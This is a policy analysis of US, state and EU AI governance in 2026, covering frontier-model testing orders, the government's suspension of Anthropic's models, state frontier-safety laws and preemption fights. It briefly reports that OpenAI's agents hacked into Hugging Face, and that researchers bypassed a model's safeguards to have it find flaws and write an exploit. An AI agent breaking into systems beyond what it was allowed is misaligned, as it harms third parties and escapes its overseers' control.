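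Under Biden, Congress had already tried to write the institute into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, and the House Science Committee approved a separate bill from Obernolte. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that four senators, two from each party, reintroduced the Senate bill on 26 February 2026.

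In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Most Democrats opposed its limits on state AI laws. The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

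Obernolte introduced the bill on CAISI, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none later that month. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, 2026), though Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws. A committee text (House Science Committee, 2026) also provides for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and what further powers it should have.

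Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much it would need. Transformer gives another reason for the lower figure, a House rule that limited how much the bill could authorise. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

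| Bill | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 version | Passed committee in the Senate; lapsed in January 2025 |
| Obernolte's 2024 bill | Passed committee in the House; lapsed in January 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2026 version | Introduced in February 2026; not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Released as a draft in June 2026; split into 11 bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Passed committee 29–0 in June 2026; no vote by the full House as of mid-September |

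H.R. 9363 would deal with only part of what went wrong in 2026. A statute might make specialists more willing to join the centre, but its director could still lose the job within days unless the law protected the post. The White House could also keep test results secret unless the law required the centre to publish them.

The bill has broad support but has not come to a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9363 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

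## The June 2026 order on testing frontier models, and what followed

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on testing frontier models. Under the order, developers could voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release, and it expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used a separate power to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer.

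### Why the White House reconsidered

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to it, for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). The European Union was in contact with Anthropic about testing the region's banks, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026). Other developers were likely to have similar models soon.

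On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering government oversight of models before their release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) called this a "sharp reversal" of the White House's hands-off approach. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which developers would release models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, so Hassett was in effect describing a licensing requirement.

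### The signing that Trump called off

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026).

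Press reports credit the reversal to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in late March, phoned the president on the day of the ceremony, according to Fortune (2026). Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced models. Semafor reported that their arguments appealed to officials at the National Economic Council, which Hassett directs, and to staff in the vice president's office. OpenAI had supported the order.

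One person familiar with the discussions said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)). "Doomers" is a mocking term for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Unnamed sources like this one may exaggerate their own side's influence, but Trump's public remark confirms that he objected to the text.

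Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later. The May draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days, but the final order cut this to 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The phone calls may explain the cut. Frazier and Rozenshtein observed that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop even an order that disclaimed any mandatory authority.

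### How the order was meant to work

Trump gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing arrangements. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
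3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence and code-making agency, consults other officials and decides. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities can strengthen their defences early.

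The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the government might see it well over a month before the public does.

Under the licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, so officials cannot cite that section as authority for one. The clause does not stop them from imposing a licence under another law, and a separate clause preserves all the powers agencies already have by statute. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model longer than 30 days.

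The new arrangements differ from the reporting duty in Order 14110 on almost every point:

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Mandatory reports | Voluntary access |
| Models covered | Those above a published amount of training computation | Those above a classified threshold on cyber tests |
| Who decides whether a model is covered | The developer can calculate it | The NSA director |
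| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and red-team results | Use of the model itself |
| Timing | From the planning stage | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Risks examined | Weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control, among others | Cyberattacks |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report them | Not covered |
| Main recipient | Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury and other agencies |
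| Power to delay a release | None | None |

Order 14409 had one clear advantage, because testers who can use a model may find abilities that its developer missed or did not report. But under Biden's order a developer could tell before training whether the reporting duty applied, whereas under Trump's it has to ask. Trump's order also covers a much narrower range of dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in the order from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that collecting details of frontier models in federal systems could attract hackers, a problem much like the one BIS faced with its proposed reports.

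Observers disagreed about how much the order changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more cautious approach, while the Congressional Research Service thought the order broadly continued the government's reliance on voluntary testing and existing powers. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer, who had criticised Biden's order for bypassing Congress, called the new order's voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to control much more of AI development. His scepticism soon looked justified, though the government used export law rather than the order.

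### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

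Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis.

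Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the AI Diffusion Rule, as the most likely basis for the directive. The act lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to cut off every non-American. As with the Diffusion Rule, a company could not have challenged the letter in court simply because Commerce lacked good reasons for it.

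The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and concluded that many weaker ones could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including one of its less capable models, Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. All this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted to redeploy its products, but the government published nothing to contradict it.

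Some observers suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The administration may have acted simply because Amazon's report alarmed it, but its secrecy makes its motive hard to judge.

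Anthropic had already done much of what Order 14409 invites developers to do. In the weeks before the launch, it had worked with the US government and UK AISI to test Fable's safeguards. It was still ordered to withdraw the model three days after release.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

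Lutnick told Anthropic that he had lifted the restrictions after it agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter refused harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic then made four commitments to the government:

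- early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing a model's safeguards
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared voluntary standard for the whole industry

Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of earlier work. But they go further than the order, because they cover more than cyber abilities and set no 30-day limit on testing. The government may therefore have gained more from an export letter that lasted 18 days than from the voluntary process Trump had just created.

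### OpenAI's restricted preview

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. The administration cleared the broad release on 8 July.

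OpenAI had judged that the flagship version of GPT-5.6 did not reach the "critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety policy. It accepted the delay as the quickest route to a wider release, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The planned framework for these reviews did not exist yet, because agencies had until August to write it.

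### Whether this was licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank and frequent critic of Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government sets the standards for new models, decides who gets them early and controls when the public can use them. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. It fears that a president could use this power to favour a company in which his family had invested, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, but no public rule would prevent them.

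The administration's answer relies on the order's wording and on how briefly the controls lasted. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release, and wanted this "as soon as possible". Lutnick said he was withdrawing the controls after an evaluation of the risks the models now presented. By this account, Commerce was responding to a particular security problem in one company's products, and OpenAI agreed to a request voluntarily.

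The think tank is right about the pressure. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its most powerful models overnight, so it could hardly treat a government request as optional. But "licensing" makes the system sound more orderly than it was. In June 2026, developers did not know which models needed approval, what they had to show, how long a decision would take or how to appeal, all of which they would normally know under a licensing system set up by statute.

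Anthropic made a similar objection. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also accepts that presidents may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide for disclosure and judicial review. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had no tool except private letters. The administration's dislike of regulation may therefore have led it to intervene more abruptly.

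### A framework that companies had to remember

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it did not publish it. The order classified the tests but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" such material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported that companies came to Washington the next day to review the text.

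*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, a developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems.

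The exclusion of open models is a significant gap. Testing before release matters even more for these models, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take back the copies. Anthropic, by contrast, could disable Fable 5 for everyone because people used it through services that it controlled. Biden's reporting duty had applied regardless of how a company planned to release its model.

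At the August meeting, officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the framework. A month later, the companies that had seen it were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). They still had questions about which models counted, and one source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". They also had questions about how to start a review and who would examine their models.

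The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release. This mattered because OpenAI's agents had recently hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Developers outside the meeting knew even less, and might not volunteer because they could not tell what they would be agreeing to (Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026)). Officials could also easily change a secret framework, because the public would have no earlier version to compare with the new one and a company could not easily prove what officials had originally promised.

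### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary safety commitments. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

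Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", but the accord has no legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also signed Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, so they have promised outside scrutiny under both presidents. Outside audits could be valuable if the auditors are independent, see unreleased models and publish what they find.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force's stated tasks include coordinating with the federal government to keep the United States ahead in AI and leading talks with industry, consumers and religious organisations.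 The announcement gave the Force no power over AI developers, though some of its leaders have considerable legal powers in their own jobs.

The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force by memorandum on 13 October to work with Clayton's group, and announced it on 5 November. The task force coordinates investigations and lawsuits involving AI, focusing on misuse by foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It may also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its stated tasks do not include testing models before release.

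The Super Intelligence Force does not appear to have published a report by December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that early counts gave them at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, with two Senate races and 25 House races undecided. From January their committees can hold hearings and demand the unpublished framework. But even if Democrats won every undecided race, they would need Republican votes to end a filibuster or override a veto.

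### What a company or a foreign government could rely on

Official statements were a poor guide to what would happen even a few weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | What an American developer could rely on | What a foreign government could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Nothing firm; a senior adviser had described FDA-style approval | Whatever access a developer chose to give |
| 21 May | No new federal process for the moment | The same |
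| 2 June | Order 14409 itself did not authorise a licence | The same; the order did not define "trusted partners" |
| 12 June | Commerce could stop access to a model the same day | No access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | A limited release to customers acceptable to the government | No assurance of access to the newest models |
| 8 July | A broad release once officials were satisfied | General access to Fable 5 and, after its broad release, GPT-5.6 |
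| 4 August | A review of up to 30 days, on terms that only some companies had seen | No assurance of early access |
| 29 September | A voluntary accord that did not limit the government's powers | Public promises by six companies, with no means of enforcing them |
| December | The same powers and voluntary arrangements, still without public criteria | The same |

A company could partly protect itself by keeping officials informed and planning for a delay, but it could not learn from any public document how long the delay would last or what would end it. Large developers can cope with some of that uncertainty, but a smaller developer that depends on a single launch may run out of money.

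Foreign governments were in a weaker position because they had no direct part in the American decisions. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the letter of 12 June made no exception for allies, so its wording covered British testers too. A European bank using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in its systems would also have lost the model that evening. When Lutnick declared on 30 June that exporting the models no longer required a licence, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on expanding its international partners' access to Mythos 5, so the legal controls were not the only obstacle.

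## Legislation: what lasted, what was delayed and what was attacked

The testing arrangements that the federal government made in 2026 depended on officials' discretion, while California, New York and Illinois enacted public duties for frontier developers within ten months. By December 2026 every federal attempt to remove these state laws had failed. But lawmakers in New York, Colorado and the European Union had cut back or postponed their own AI laws before the main duties applied.

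### Three state laws on frontier developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must follow it.

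The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. It covers three ways this could happen:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
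- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger.

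SB 53 does not let California stop a release, and it does not require outside testing of models. Each developer writes its own framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its duties copy California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. According to the New York State Senate's text of the law, large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years, and pay the state's costs of administering the law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can issue further rules.

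Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law draws heavily on the other two but is the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
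| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from 1 January 2028 |
| Reporting critical incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws reach well beyond the three states. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, and few developers would give that up. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country.

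### How the revoked order's threshold passed into state law

California and New York define a frontier model using the threshold from Biden's reporting duty, more than 10^26 operations, and their wording is almost the same as the order's. The three kinds of catastrophic risk in their laws also closely match the three dangerous abilities in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Trump revoked the order eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, but state lawmakers could still copy a definition that developers already knew.

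Unlike Biden's order, both states' laws count the computation used to fine-tune or otherwise modify a model, as well as the original training run. The states left out the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, so a specialised biology model that used a thousandth of the computation in the general threshold is no longer covered. They also dropped the reports on large computing clusters. The order would have sent information only to the federal government, but the states require developers to publish much of it.

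The number also became harder to change. The order set it as a placeholder until the Commerce Department defined something better, but California's legislature has to pass a new law to change it.

### Three attempts in Congress

Congress can preempt state laws, or override them with federal law. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. They chose that bill because it followed a budget procedure that opponents cannot filibuster. But the procedure allows only provisions that affect the budget, so the Senate version tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

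Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, and then abandoned the compromise. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from the bill. The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clear the ban would fail.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes how they sought support in November. An attempt to attach a preemption measure to the yearly defence bill failed. *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (PYMNTS) reports that in early 2026 they planned to add it to a package of bills on children's online safety, hoping to attract Democrats. By the end of November, Congress had still not passed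 a preemption law.

### Why an executive order cannot preempt a state law

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties superior to state law, but an executive order is neither. An order can sometimes override state law if it carries out a power Congress has delegated to the president, but no statute gives the president power over state AI laws.

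People on both sides of the debate accept this. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption, wrote that the president cannot "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, said the authority ultimately lies with Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026).

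In Order 14365, Trump therefore used indirect methods:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue, for instance, that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against California's rules on pork from other states.
- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose some federal broadband funding, specifically money for purposes other than building networks. Congress created that programme, and states can argue that the president may not add conditions Congress did not set.
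- **Agency action.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify onerous laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

Agencies were slow to carry this out. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but Commerce's review and the FTC's statement were both stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a draft statement, which describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

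The FTC's theory fits the frontier laws poorly because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to publish documents and report incidents, not to change what its model tells users. Also, a policy statement is only guidance, so a court could disregard it.

As of late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling. The order also did not stop other states from legislating. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed its law the following year. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may still have discouraged other states from introducing bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

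### Preemption after the November elections

The most serious attempt at a federal replacement was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how AI is used. In exchange, large developers would have faced outside audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

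As written, these duties were stronger than those in any of the state laws. But the audit and transparency requirements would have expired after three years, along with the limits on states, unless Congress renewed them. California, by contrast, set no end date for SB 53's main duties.

The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place general laws, protections for children and rules for businesses that use AI. Saxena reported in September that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" under the bill.

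Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. In March, Blackburn had proposed narrow preemption that would displace state laws only where they conflict with her bill (Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*).

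Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That leaves them four votes short of ending a filibuster, and 11 senators and about 31 representatives short of overriding a veto. Before 2029, a strong federal law is therefore unlikely without Trump's agreement, and a law that simply removes the states' rules is also unlikely. If neither side gives way, the state laws will stay in force.

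Like any state law, SB 53 gives way to federal law that preempts it. It lets California accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. Congress could therefore replace part of California's system without ending the duty to report.

### New York cut its law back before it took effect

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. In an accompanying memorandum, she argued that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

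New York's original RAISE bill used a test based on both 10^26 operations and computing costs of more than $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue test and delayed enforcement until 2027. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

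The original bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text omits this ban, which is a greater loss than the lower fines because the ban was the bill's only direct limit on releasing a dangerous model. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, 98 days after she signed the original bill. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that both houses of the legislature had approved the amendment.

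### Colorado replaced its law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, and required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Polis had doubts about the act, and in his signing letter he urged legislators to revise it before it took effect on 1 February 2026.

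Colorado legislators could not agree on a revision to the state's AI act in time, so in August 2025 they used a special session of less than a week to postpone its start to 30 June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the act in court. Before any court ruled, legislators passed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, 47 days before the original act would have taken effect. According to EPIC, the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

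The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but they do not fully explain the change, since Polis had wanted one for two years and businesses had lobbied for it throughout. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office the whole time, so the policy weakened without a change of government, as with Britain's missing bill on frontier models.

The original act was replaced two years after it passed, before anyone had to comply with it. Waiting turned out to be the better choice for businesses, because those that had spent money preparing lost some of that investment. This may encourage companies to wait the next time a legislature passes an AI law with a distant start date.

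### The European Union delayed one part of its AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were set to start in stages. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties on "high-risk" systems were to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

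In July 2025 a spokesman for the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, ruled out a pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later. The technical standards that would help companies comply with the high-risk duties were late, and European companies had been asking for more time. The proposal then needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote.

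According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. It delayed those duties until 2 December 2027 and the duties for products until 2 August 2028. It also tightened the act by adding bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

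The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which had already applied for almost a year. Those duties covered relatively few developers, many of which had signed a code of practice explaining how to comply. The high-risk duties would have applied to many more companies, most of which had not yet had to do anything. The delay therefore left in place the parts of the act that matter most for frontier safety but weakened protection for people whom AI systems assess for jobs or loans.

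### Which parts of the laws held

| Change | Who had to agree | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking Order 14110 | The president | One signature |
| Amending the RAISE Act | New York's legislature and governor | 98 days from signing the original bill |
| Postponing Colorado's act | Colorado's legislature and governor | Less than a week in special session |
| Replacing Colorado's act | Colorado's legislature and governor | Nearly two years from signing the original act |
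| Postponing the EU's high-risk duties | European Parliament and Council, after a Commission proposal | About eight months from the proposal |

Outside attacks on these laws achieved less than pressure on the lawmakers who had passed them. Trump could not cancel SB 53, and Congress did not, but the legislatures and governors of New York and Colorado could change their states' laws on their own. The table also shows that a legislature can act very quickly when its members agree. Unlike an executive order, a law can be changed only if several bodies agree, usually in public, and its supporters have a chance to object at each stage.

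Laws were also easier to change before companies had to comply with them. Lawmakers made all their changes to the RAISE Act and Colorado's act before that point, and the EU postponed only duties that had not begun. The airbag and DACA cases had shown that people who already rely on a policy can help defend it in court. In these legislatures, the lack of reliance mattered politically, because companies that had not yet paid to comply had more reason to lobby against the laws. Illinois has taken the same risk by not starting its audits until 2028.

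The duties that lasted best were also those that required the least of developers. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law made that practice compulsory, which is useful if a company later wants to stop, and let the state punish false statements. But SB 53's survival is weak evidence that a law limiting what companies may build or release would last as well. New York dropped the only such limit in its bill, which had not yet prevented any developer from releasing a model.

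Part of a law can also remain without effect for lack of funding. SB 53 provides for a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that section applies only if legislators set aside money for it.

It is also too early to call the state laws durable. On 1 December 2026, SB 53 had been law for 428 days, counted from Newsom's signature, 20 fewer than Order 14110 lasted. It has not yet been through a change of governor, which California will have in January 2027.

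### Why fixed thresholds age badly

A law that is hard to change can stay in force after it has stopped covering the right models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use training computation as the test of which models are dangerous enough to regulate, but developers keep getting the same ability from less computation. If better methods halved the amount needed each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2027, one sixteenth of the laws' threshold. A company could then release a model with that ability without having to publish a safety report or report an incident.

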